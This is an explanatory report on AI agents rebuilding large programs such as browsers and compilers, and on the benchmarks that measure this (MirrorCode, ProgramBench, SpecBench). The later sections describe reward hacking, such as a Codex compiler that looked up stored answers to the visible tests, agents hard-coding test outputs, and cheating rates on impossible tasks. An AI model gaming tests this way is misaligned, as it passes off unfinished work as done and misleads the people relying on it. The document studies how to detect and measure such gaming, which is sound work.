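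The agents had borrowed some parts, though, including Taffy, a library that calculates the layout of certain kinds of web page. Layout is a large part of what a browser does. Lin said he had never told the agents how much they should write themselves. One agent also brought in QuickJS, an existing engine for JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because other agents hadn't finished the browser's own engine. At the time of the interview, the agents had switched JavaScript off. Lin had wanted a task big enough to test his system for coordinating agents, and never intended FastRender to be a usable browser.

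### One person, one agent, 20,000 lines

Annoyed by the publicity around FastRender, a programmer called embedding-shape built a competing browser, described in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch in 20K LOC*. embedding-shape set a three-day limit and allowed no third-party Rust libraries, only what comes with the operating system. The browser had to run on Linux, Windows and macOS. A single Codex agent using GPT-5.2 wrote it from a file of requirements.

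The result has about 20,000 lines. Willison opened his blog in this browser too and found everything in the right place, apart from one missing image. He also found the code fairly readable. By then, he put FastRender at about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many. He had assumed that a browser would take millions of lines and an elaborate system of agents, but he changed his mind.

FastRender has about 80 times as many lines as the small browser, but this doesn't show that the extra code was wasted. Both browsers could display Willison's fairly simple blog, each with a small mistake, but FastRender's agents were also working on a JavaScript engine and many rarer features of web design that the blog may not use. A talented engineer also directed the small browser's agent for three days, while nobody directed FastRender's agents. A better comparison would run both browsers through the Web Platform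 Tests, a public test suite for browsers, and count the passes.

A line count shows little beyond how much code there is. About 6,000 of the small browser's 20,000 lines only support Windows and macOS. FastRender's code included a modified copy of Taffy, as well as two JavaScript engines that weren't running pages. Removing 500 duplicated lines improves a program but makes it look like a smaller achievement. Length also isn't good evidence of effort when an agent produces thousands of lines an hour.

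### Larger builds since then

Models have improved a lot since January. In October 2026 the programmer Senko Rašić started a third browser, called SWB, to see how AI would manage a large project over time without technical help. In *AI is building me a web browser*, Rašić (2026) explains that he only tells Claude which websites should work. If Claude asks him a technical question, he tells it to do whatever it recommends. After seven weeks, SWB had about 400,000 lines of browser code and 500,000 lines of tests.

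SWB does much more than FastRender could in January. It runs JavaScript with an engine that Claude wrote, and Rašić regularly uses it to read websites. Claude uses Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google's Chrome, as an oracle. It writes a small test, checks what Chromium does and makes SWB do the same. All 2,745 elements on the BBC's page are within two pixels of where Chromium puts them. Rašić paid nothing extra, because Claude works on SWB with whatever is left of his $100-a-month subscription. The work would have cost $7,000 to $10,000 at pay-per-token prices.

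Coordination was still a problem in the first few days, when Claude started many agents at once. They edited the same files and spent much of their time on the resulting conflicts. Rašić then told Claude to work on one feature at a time, with one agent at a time, and the work has gone smoothly since. Cursor avoided such conflicts by having planners divide up the work, but Rašić was in no hurry and could do without planners.

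Carlini's most serious complaint was that new features kept breaking old ones at around 100,000 lines, but Rašić reports no such trouble at 400,000. The newer model, Opus 5.5, probably explains much of the difference, though the huge number of tests and the slower way of working may also have helped. Rašić's evidence is limited to what he notices as a user, since he doesn't know Rust and has never looked at the code. The browser also still has trouble with complicated web apps, which rely on a huge number of browser functions that Claude has to add one by one. Someone could test how much of the improvement comes from the model by giving a current one Carlini's original task and tests.

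Teams of agents have also become better at finishing large jobs. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check line by line. One agent led the other 999, and they claimed tasks and shared notes in a database. In an earlier project on the same theorem, Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. This time they finished in 28.7 hours, and their proof was a seventh as long as the earlier project's 13-million-line proof.

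A proof suits a large team of agents better than a browser does. Anthropic could give the agents a list of 60 statements to prove, along with 47 smaller results from the earlier project, and a program could check with certainty whether each proof was correct. In a browser, an agent can draw a button correctly and still cover up the text beside it.

### What to ask about a demonstration

If a company announced that its agents had built a spreadsheet program in a weekend with no human help, the first questions would be where the tests came from and whether an engineer changed them along the way, as Carlini did when his agents got stuck on the kernel. If the agents could check every formula against Excel, their success may not carry over to a program that nobody has written before.

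Some of what the agents borrowed is easy to see, because a project normally lists the libraries it uses. It is harder to notice when a program calls another program, as Claude's compiler calls GCC, and harder still to tell what came from the model's training data. Rašić has Claude keep a public record of every library and article it relies on. That record can't cover what the model learned in training, but it is more than most demonstrations offer.

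Finally, the company should be able to say what doesn't work. Anthropic did this quite well: the instructions that come with *claudes c compiler* warn that nobody has checked that any of the code is correct, and that the documentation may contain false claims. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, writes that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. If the spreadsheet's makers have no list of faults, they may not have looked for any. A buyer could start by opening an old, messy workbook from their own accounts department in the new spreadsheet and checking whether the totals still agree.

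## Measuring how much of a program an agent can rebuild, and how fast

The people behind the compiler and the browsers each chose one program and reported the result. In a benchmark, researchers give many models the same fixed set of tasks under the same rules, so the results include failures as well as successes. Two benchmarks for rebuilding whole programs came out in 2026, *ProgramBench* in May and the full version of *MirrorCode* in June. Epoch AI developed *MirrorCode* with METR, and *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) introduced the full version as a way to find the largest software project that AI can complete on its own.

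Claude Opus 4.7 came first in the initial results of both benchmarks, solving 56% of MirrorCode but none of ProgramBench's 200 tasks.

### How MirrorCode works

MirrorCode's 25 programs include small Unix utilities, tools for compressing or encrypting files, biology software, and interpreters, which are programs that run code written in a particular language. Epoch AI sorts them into small, medium and large. An attempt goes like this:

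1. The agent gets the original program, its documentation and the visible tests. It can run the program on any input and see the output, but it can't open the file and study the machine code. It has no source code and no internet connection.
2. Epoch AI tells the agent which programming language to use.
3. The agent writes its copy. Whenever it likes, it can use a tool that scores the copy on the visible tests.
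4. When the agent submits its code, Epoch AI moves the code to a separate environment that doesn't contain the original. A copy that secretly called the original would therefore fail.
5. A script runs all the tests, including the held-out ones, which make up 34% of the total on average. The copy must print exactly what the original printed, and it has to pass every test to solve the task.

Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. Some come from the program's own test suite and some from real-world data, and Epoch AI produced others with the help of a language model. To check whether the rules prevented cheating, Epoch AI also told an agent to cheat to get a high score, but the agent never succeeded.

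Each attempt on the current leaderboard has an unusually large budget of up to 10 billion tokens and seven days. Epoch AI points out that many other benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10, even for work that would take a person weeks.

### gotree in 14 hours

Epoch AI's main example is gotree, the biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251.

Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week. The agent took 14 hours, so it was roughly 6 to 49 times as fast. The difference is larger in calendar time, because the agent also works at night and at weekends. Two weeks is 24 times as long as 14 hours, and 17 weeks is 204 times as long. To match the agent's price, an engineer would have to work for about $3 an hour if the job took 80 hours, or 37 cents an hour if it took 680.

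All these figures depend on a rough estimate. The top of Epoch AI's range is more than eight times the bottom, and METR's timings of quick fixes showed that people can badly misjudge how long even much smaller jobs take. The size of the factor also matters to a company, since an agent saves an engineer two weeks at a factor of 6, but at 49 the company could rebuild programs that nobody would have considered worth the trouble.

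The comparison also leaves out some costs. Somebody had to choose gotree, check that the task was possible and collect more than 2,000 tests, and a company replacing its own old program would have to do similar work itself. Failed attempts cost money too. If an agent succeeds in half of its attempts at a program, the company will need two attempts on average, which doubles the cost. Running them one after the other also halves the speed-up.

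Even gotree is unsolved under MirrorCode's own rule, although Epoch AI writes that Opus 4.7 "solved" it. Epoch AI explains in a footnote that the best copies passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing one for a rarely used command that changes the dates in a tree. Most biologists would probably never notice the mistake, but a biologist who relied on that command could publish a wrong date.

### MirrorCode's scores

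According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, GPT-5.5 came second in June with 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro third with 32%. All the models could reliably rebuild small programs, such as uuid, which generates identification codes, but none rebuilt a large one. Failed copies usually still passed at least 90% of the tests, so most failures were near misses like gotree.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, gives the example of a larger target, pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code, nearly four times as many as gotree. Epoch AI let an agent work on one of the largest tasks for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. No model had solved a large program by then, so this attempt presumably failed too, though the agent's copy may have done most of what the original does.

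Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The trend in costs was less clear. On the same tasks, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as the older GPT-5, but Opus 4.7 cost only a third as much as Opus 4.1.

The June percentages aren't comparable with those on Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard, where a model could do better than Opus 4.7 did in June and still get a lower percentage. The leaderboard leaves out the small programs that every model could rebuild and uses the 15 medium and large ones. The agent usually has to write each program once in Go and once in Ada, a much less common language. With three attempts at each task, a model makes 90 attempts. The token limit is ten times what it was in June, except for the large programs, but there is now a seven-day time limit, which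 would rule out the 19-day run.

### How ProgramBench works

As in MirrorCode, the agent can run the original program but not inspect it. The main difference is that the agent sees no tests, so it has to decide for itself what to try, and it finds out how well it did only after submitting its final copy.

With 200 programs, Yang and colleagues couldn't write the tests by hand, so they had an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 do it. The agent could read each program's source code and existing tests. It wrote new tests, measured how much of the source code they ran, and then wrote more tests to reach the rest. This produced 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program.

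An agent can easily write useless tests. If a test checks only that the program ends without an error, a copy that does nothing will pass. Yang and colleagues therefore had a script flag weak tests for the agent to rewrite. An obviously wrong dummy program passed 18.5% of the tests without this step and 3.7% with it. They then removed the tests that the dummy still passed and any that the original program didn't pass every time.

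On average, the finished tests ran 79.7% of the lines in a program's source code, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. But many of the projects' own tests were unit tests, which check single functions rather than the whole program. Yang and colleagues also looked at 12 projects, including FFmpeg, that had tests for the whole program. In those, the projects' own tests ran slightly more of the code than the finished tests did (66% against 62%).

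| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Language of the copy | Epoch AI decides | The agent decides |
| Tests the agent can see | About two-thirds | None |
| Source of the tests | The program's developers, real-world data, and Epoch AI with a language model | An agent with access to the source code, which also reused existing tests |
| What a test compares | Everything the program prints | Parts of the text, exit codes or files |
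| Limit per attempt | 10 billion tokens and 7 days (leaderboard) | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
| Condition for solving a task | Passing every test | Passing every test |
| First result for Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

### ProgramBench's scores since May

None of the nine models in the original paper solved a task. Yang and colleagues also counted the tasks that a model "almost" solved, meaning its copy passed at least 95% of the tests. For a program with 770 tests, a copy could fail 38 and still count. Opus 4.7 almost solved six of the 200 tasks (3%).

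All the models tended to do well or badly on the same programs. They did best on simple tools like fzf, which searches through lists, and worst on complex ones like FFmpeg and the interpreter for the programming language PHP.

A week after the release, GPT-5.5 became the first model to solve a task. By 11 May, Yang and colleagues' leaderboard showed that it had solved one task (0.5%) and almost solved 27 (13.5%). The almost-solved score had more than quadrupled, while the main score had barely changed.

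The program GPT-5.5 solved was cmatrix, which fills the screen with falling characters like those in the film *The Matrix*. In *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1*, Cheng (2026) found that most of the cmatrix tests check how the program handles command-line options. Very few involve the animation, and those only check that something happened. A copy could probably pass with an animation that looks quite wrong. John Yang, the benchmark's lead author, calls cmatrix one of the easiest programs in the set.

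In an interview for Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), Yang guessed that a model would reach 80% in a year or a year and a half. On 1 September 2026, a third-party list of results on the benchmark by Yang and colleagues already ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first with 87.6%, without defining the percentage. Yang's guess was far too cautious if 87.6% is the share of tasks the model solved, but the model may have solved only a few tasks if it is the average share of tests its copies passed.

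The 87.6% is more likely to be the average share of tests passed than the share of tasks solved. With 200 tasks, the share solved would normally be a multiple of 0.5%, which 87.6% isn't, though it could be if someone combined several runs or left out some programs. As an average, 87.6% would be impressive but hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably show how much of a program works, because one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. For example, a rebuilt version of "members" that worked perfectly except that it never saved anything to disk might still pass most of the tests.

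Both benchmarks will need scores for newer models, because Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are no longer the strongest and Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2.

### Are ProgramBench's tasks possible?

Soon after ProgramBench's release, critics argued that it was partly impossible because the agent that wrote the tests could read source code that the agent being tested can't see.

Suppose the programmer of "members" added a command, "members tidy", that removes duplicate entries, but left it out of the manual. An agent that reads the source code will find the command and write a test for it. A second agent, given only the program and the manual, could run the command and see what it does, but wouldn't think to try it. It will fail that test, however good it is at programming, and therefore fail the whole task.

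One critic found what appears to be a real case in seqtk, a tool for working with biological sequences. The tests use two commands that the documentation doesn't mention, and the agent that wrote the tests seems to have known this. Another critic found that the documentation for FFmpeg, a huge program that handles hundreds of audio and video formats, was little more than a note that the manual was online, where the agent rebuilding the program couldn't read it.

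Yang and colleagues anticipated the general objection, arguing that an agent can find out about any behavior in the tests by running the same command on the original program. They also report checking all 200 tasks and finding no test that used an undocumented option or command. The seqtk example seems to contradict this. Both claims could be true if seqtk's help text lists commands that its manual leaves out, but the critic's account makes that unlikely.

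The argument that everything is discoverable is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent can find "members tidy" only if it already knows the name. Yang seems to accept that the search is part of the challenge. He told Snorkel AI that the benchmark tests curiosity, and that an agent's skill as a software engineer doesn't matter if it hasn't tried enough inputs. Testing curiosity is reasonable when an agent could think of what to try, such as a format that FFmpeg handles in an unusual way, but finding a command with an unknown name is mostly luck.

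Another complaint is less serious. A critic noticed that many tests, including 79 for one program (about a tenth of its total), carried a label showing that the original program had failed them. The label means that Yang and colleagues had excluded those tests from the score. The excluded tests show that the agent that wrote the tests made many mistakes, and that the researchers caught at least some of them.

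Cheng also doubts that the task is realistic, because programmers rarely have a finished executable of the software they are supposed to write. That is true of new software, but a company does have one when it wants to replace an old system whose source code it has lost or no longer has anyone able to read.

Yang and colleagues didn't test people on these tasks, though a human comparison would help. An engineer who tried some of MirrorCode's tasks by hand to gauge their difficulty said that copying a program exactly is really difficult unless it is trivial or very well specified. Even with a tool that generates large numbers of inputs to find odd cases, the engineer couldn't remember ever getting a perfect score. To copy a bug, the engineer had to work out what the program was meant to do and why it went wrong, then spoil a clean design to get the same wrong answers. Decimal numbers and the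 computer's language settings caused other differences between the copy and the original.

A score of 0% on ProgramBench therefore doesn't mean that the models did worse than a programmer would have. Yang says he couldn't write FFmpeg from scratch in a month. An engineer given 17 weeks to rebuild gotree might well have missed one test in 2,001 too.

### Why the same model scored 56% and 0%

Program size can't explain the difference. The median program in ProgramBench is just over half the size of gotree, and some are far smaller. Opus 4.7 could rebuild gotree almost perfectly, so it should have been able to rebuild at least a few of these. ProgramBench's individual tests aren't stricter either. Many of them only check for certain words in the output, while MirrorCode compares every character.

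The visible tests are probably the most important difference. Suppose an agent's copy of "members" sorts Anna de Vries under V, and the original sorts her under D. In MirrorCode, there is a good chance that a visible test includes a similar name, in which case the agent sees the test fail, runs the original and corrects the mistake. In ProgramBench, the agent will find the mistake only if it thinks to try such a name. The visible tests also show which parts of the program the held-out tests are likely to cover.

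ProgramBench's agents also made much less effort. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program, compared with $251 on gotree. GPT-5.4 spent 33 cents. It typically wrote nearly all its code at once, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it. The time limit was rarely the reason, since the agent stopped on its own in 98.1% of the attempts.

Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the limits didn't hold the models back. That is probably right for those models in that harness, but a model might have kept going if it had received feedback that its copy was wrong. In MirrorCode, an agent that has passed 1,900 of its visible tests can see that others still fail, so it has a reason to keep working for a few more hours.

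The two groups also chose their tasks differently. Epoch AI and METR had few enough programs to check by hand, and spent a lot of time removing unfair ones. ProgramBench's automatic method produced eight times as many programs, which gives a broader picture but lets more bad tests through. When a task requires a perfect score, a single bad test makes it impossible. If one test in 1,000 were unfair, and the unfair tests were spread at random, a program with 770 tests would have about a 46% chance of containing no unfair tests.

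Unfair tests can't be the whole explanation, though. Most copies in ProgramBench failed more than one or two tests. Even when copies were allowed to fail 5% of the tests, only six of Opus 4.7's passed. The researchers could measure how much visible tests matter by giving ProgramBench's agents two-thirds of the tests and running the agents again with a larger budget.

The two scores apply to different situations for someone who wants to replace a program. MirrorCode is closer to the case of a company that has a good set of tests, or years of records of what the old program did with real inputs, while ProgramBench is closer to that of a company with only the program and an incomplete manual. The second company could improve its chances by collecting inputs and outputs before starting the agent.

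### Whether the models remember the original code

The programs in both benchmarks are open source, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. An agent may therefore recall details such as how gotree stores a tree, instead of working them out from how the program behaves. That would make the scores a poor guide to programs whose code was never public, which are the ones a company is most likely to want to rebuild.

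Internet access makes cheating much worse. When Yang and colleagues allowed it, a panel of nine AI judges flagged 20% to 36% of the three stronger models' attempts as cheating, mostly for looking up the source code, though the judges often disagreed with each other.

Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that the models had memorized them. Models solved several programs that showed no such signs, and failed to solve some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorization wasn't the main cause of the results, but it can't rule out that memorization helped.

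The solved programs without signs of memorization are the better evidence. The failures don't show much, because the programs a model remembers best may also be the hardest. Famous programs appear in the training data many times and are often large. A model could remember much of such a program and benefit from that, but still fail to finish rebuilding it.

A screen that looks only for copied text can also miss some of what a model learned in training. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, point out that two pieces of code can do the same thing without looking alike, so a model may have learned how a function works even if it never repeats the original text. To study this, they compared two versions of the language model Olmo-3-32B, only one of which had seen certain code in training. They gave both versions the first line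 of a function, with its name and inputs, and measured how closely the code they wrote resembled the original in its text and in what it did.

To prevent word-for-word copying, Yang and colleagues forbade agents from using the original program's language. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, as one would expect if they had been relying on memory. But all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the other models' scores hardly changed. The ban often led models to use Python, which they may simply be better at. The Opus models' drop could also reflect how well they write the new language, so the experiment can't show how much they remembered. A model could also remember how a program works and rewrite it in another language.

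Models can also prepare by practising on similar tasks. *ProgramGym* (October 2026) describes a way to produce many training tasks for agents that rebuild programs. Like a task in ProgramBench, each one consists of an executable, its documentation and tests of its behavior. Yang and colleagues had already noted that their own method could produce training data. Practising on other programs isn't cheating, and it may make a model better at trying unusual inputs. But the model's score would then rise faster than its ability to do other kinds of programming.

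Epoch AI keeps three of its 25 programs secret so that developers can't train their models on those tasks. It expects the models would also do well on code they have never seen. The best test would be an unpublished program written after the model was trained.

### METR's time horizon

Epoch AI's estimate for gotree compares an agent with a person on one program. METR makes this comparison on a wide range of tasks, most of them in software, and combines the results into a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert needs for tasks that an agent should complete half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works, which may be only a few minutes.

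METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have reached a time horizon of about one working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year. METR had found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or slightly more than threefold growth a year.

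The human times are a weak point here as well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier version from January, included 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that the time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ from each other. A time horizon of 40 hours could then really be 17 hours or 92. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation, so the speed of progress is more certain than the length of the time horizons.

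However, a doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI. Above that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

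Opus 4.7 came within one test of rebuilding gotree, which Epoch AI estimates would take an engineer at least two weeks. Months later, METR estimated the time horizon of newer models at one week. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the time horizon is an average over many kinds of task, and gotree may be easier for an agent than its length suggests. Much of an engineer's time would go into writing more than 40 commands, which an agent can do quickly, and the agent can settle any question about correct behavior by checking the original program. Some of METR's new tasks have no such reference. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful.

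## Passing the visible tests without building a working system

A test suite is a sample of what a program should do, and the sample stops being representative once someone adjusts the program to fit it. Suppose a program handles 90% of its users' requests correctly. It would pass about 53 of 59 tests chosen at random from all those requests. An agent that can see the six failures could add a special case for each, and the program would then pass all 59 tests but still get about 10% of other requests wrong.

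Some fixes are broader. If a test shows that an agent's copy of "members" lists Anna de Vries in the wrong place, the agent can correct the sorting rule, which also puts Jan van Dijk in the right place, or it can add an exception for Anna. Both changes raise the score by the same amount, so an agent that is only trying to raise its score has no reason to prefer correcting the rule.

### Twenty features and 190 pairs

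The problem gets worse as programs grow. Suppose "members" has 20 features, such as searching, sorting and export, and a programmer writes three tests for each, or 60 in total. But 20 features form 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and any pair may interact. For example, searching and sorting may each work alone, while sorting the results of a search brings back the members the search left out.

With 40 features, three tests for each would double the total to 120, but the number of pairs of features would rise to 780, and the number of groups of three would rise from 1,140 to 9,880. Most of these combinations probably cause no trouble, but nobody knows in advance which ones will.

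### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) measures how often agents get individual features right but combinations of them wrong. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating system kernel. The researchers' own version of the parser has about 1,500 lines, and their kernel has about 110,000.

In SpecBench, the agent gets a written specification, a skeleton of the program and, on average, 59 visible tests. Each visible test covers one feature, while the held-out tests, 93 on average, combine features. For example, in one task the agent builds a database. Separate visible tests check whether it can join two tables (JOIN) and summarize rows by category (GROUP BY), and a held-out test does both in one query. MirrorCode also holds back tests, about a third of its total, but SpecBench's held-out tests deliberately differ in kind from its visible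 ones. Zhao and colleagues say the held-out tests add no new requirements, because the specification already covers the combinations.

The main measure is a gap:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

If a program passes 58 of 59 visible tests (98.3%) and 56 of 93 held-out tests (60.2%), the gap between its pass rates is about 38 percentage points. A small gap doesn't always mean that a program works well, because a program that passes no tests has a gap of zero.

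Zhao and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. A separate program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code and used one of three search methods to decide which version the agent should continue from. Nearly all the combinations of agent and search method came close to a full score on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code's held-out scores were about 43 to 48 points below its visible scores with all three search methods.

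Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th percentile, the gap that one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size (28 in the abstract). The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines. For those over 25,000 lines it was 100 points, which means that a program passed every visible test and no held-out ones. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (the fit has an R² of 0.21), so it is a poor predictor of any single result. Some small programs contain features that interact in difficult ways, and some large ones divide into independent parts.

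Size may also not be the only cause. The small programs average 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, or one test for every 96 lines. The large ones average 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests, or one for every 844 lines. The agents didn't get much more time for large programs either. Each step could last 10 minutes, or 20 for compilers, and a typical run with one of the search methods took two to four hours. An agent with ten times as many tests and ten times as much time might have done much better on the kernel.

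Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest didn't close them. Longer searches didn't reliably help either. As the number of steps grew, the typical gap persisted and the worst gaps often widened. By then the agents had little left to gain on the visible tests, and the held-out tests didn't influence the search.

### A compiler that stored the answers

The most blatant failure came from Codex on the C compiler task. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC and stored their output in a table. Its 2,900-line compiler computed a hash of a C program's text, looked it up in the table and produced an executable that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

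Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program selected the table instead because it compared only visible scores.

The agents that decompiled *Modern Warfare 2* also tried to cheat their check at first, but deliberate tricks were rare in SpecBench. Far more often, an agent wrote features that worked alone but didn't share information. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. When a query joined an employee table to a department table and grouped the result by department, the GROUP BY code couldn't find the department column because the JOIN code hadn't passed it on. Other programs worked in general but failed on unusual inputs.

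### Gaming or incomplete skill?

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as a sign of gaming. Yet they write that the database wasn't a case of an agent "deliberately reward hacking".

Part of this is a question of definition, since an agent can raise its score without achieving the purpose of the task and without meaning to deceive anyone. But an agent that has written a working JOIN deserves its points for JOIN, even if the rest of its database is unfinished. A table of stored answers is a fake. The distinction matters because stricter checks would catch the fake, while the unfinished database may need a stronger model or more time.

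Combining features is also harder than writing them one by one, so an honest programmer would probably have a gap too. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure the size of that gap, but they did test Claude's C compiler, which Carlini's agents wrote without using SpecBench's visible tests for this task. About half of the held-out tests, however, came from a GCC test suite that the agents had used. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Most of the failures involved invalid programs. For example, the compiler accepted a call with three arguments to a function that takes two, which GCC rejects.

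Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that reward hacking also occurs under human supervision. But Carlini's agents worked largely unsupervised, and they never saw the visible tests, so they can't have fitted their compiler to them. A simpler explanation is that the GCC suite didn't check how a compiler handles invalid programs, so the agents never learned that the compiler should reject invalid programs. SpecBench's own agents had a median gap of 55 points on this task. Some of that gap is probably also due to held-out tests that cover things the visible tests leave out.

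The shrinking of SpecBench's gap as models become more capable is harder to interpret. The gap would shrink if it mostly measured skill, but SpecBench's tasks can be done without cheating, and a strong model has less need to cheat on a task that it can do. According to NIST, the US government's standards agency, more capable models generally cheated more when researchers gave them coding tasks that were impossible without cheating.

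One SpecBench experiment tests the two explanations more directly. Zhao and colleagues added combinations of features to the visible tests and left the held-out tests unchanged. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which is equivalent to one of the task's 11 held-out tests. The agents could evidently make the features work together once a visible test required it. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, as the agents struggled to satisfy more tests at once. The gap barely changed on several other tasks. Missing tests were therefore the main problem for the database, but the compiler seems to have been too difficult for the agents.

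Changing the visible tests without changing their meaning could further separate the two causes. For instance, a real database would still pass if someone renamed the table of employees. The lookup-table compiler would probably fail if someone added a single space to a test program, because the code calculated from the program's text would no longer match.

Researchers could also give the agent the option to stop instead of cheating, which should reduce cheating but wouldn't supply a missing skill. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with impossible tasks in which this option cut cheating from 54% to 9%. Instructions also have some effect. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when the prompt discouraged cheating. Running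 SpecBench with both changes would show how much of its gap comes from agents choosing to cheat.

The tests themselves can also create a gap. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of changes to real codebases, are broken. Some of the hidden tests reject correct code because it lacks a detail that the task never mentioned. SpecBench is less exposed to this problem because its researchers' own versions pass all the tests, but those tests could still require something that the specification leaves open.

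Agents can also use visible tests honestly. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents received a series of requests for changes to the same program. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 scored 4 to 5 points higher when the tests for earlier requests stayed in the codebase. Those tests protected existing features and revealed names and conventions that later requests relied on. The increase was about the same whether an agent or people had written the earlier code.

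### Checking for cheating by reading the code

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared several ways of distinguishing cheating from honest failure. They gave agents 154 hard problems from programming competitions, with visible tests that the agents could read and edit. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They ran the held-out tests, checked whether the agent had edited the test files, and had language models judge the finished code. A person reviewed the solutions that any of these methods flagged.

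Nine of the problems had faulty tests, some of which rejected correct answers. On the other 145, Codex with GPT-5 wrote test answers into its code in 0.7% of attempts, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4 did so in 2.1%. In another 20.7% of its attempts, Claude Code used a rule that worked only for some inputs. One such program solved small cases properly and printed 0 for all large ones, because 0 was usually right. Gabor and colleagues count these rules as undesirable but not as reward hacking. On the nine faulty problems, Codex wrote test answers into its code in four cases and Claude Code in three, though an agent may have no other way to pass a test that rejects correct answers.

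SpecBench would count a program that passes the visible tests but fails a held-out one as a gap. EvilGenie produced 14 such programs. Seven were reward hacks, three used a partial rule, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Excluding the faulty problems leaves nine, only two of which were reward hacks. These numbers are small, and competition problems aren't compilers, but they show how often a gap can have an innocent cause. Each of the honest programs failed only one held-out test, so the number of failures is a useful clue to the cause.

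Held-out tests also missed some bad programs. Three of Claude Code's partial rules passed every visible and held-out test. In other cases, Claude Code stored a few answers but still failed the visible tests, so checking only the programs that passed would have missed these cases.

The automated judges did better. On the 145 sound problems, GPT-5 caught every known case of reward hacking and wrongly flagged only one program. But there were only 12 known cases across all the problems, and people didn't read every program that the methods had passed. Gabor and colleagues also warn that judges have done substantially worse on changes to real codebases, where there is much more code to read.

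How often agents cheat depends heavily on the task. Shetty and Jain (2025) found that 30% of the solutions to a set of speed-optimization tasks were reward hacks, including some that passed the correctness tests. They had GPT-5 judge each solution several times and took the majority verdict, after checking hundreds of the detected hacks by hand.

SpecBench's gap is therefore best read as how much the visible tests overrate a program, and it is a poor estimate of how often agents cheat.

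### Newer models

SpecBench's published results cover models from early 2026 and earlier. Newer models may have smaller gaps, but most of the available figures for them are about deliberate shortcuts, which caused only a few of SpecBench's failures.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, gives the company's own figures from training. On a large group of coding tasks, the model earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts to cheat were far more common. On tasks shared with other recent models, an automated check flagged 20% of the new model's episodes and up to 28% of the others'. Anthropic counts only attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials, so a database whose features don't work together wouldn't count.

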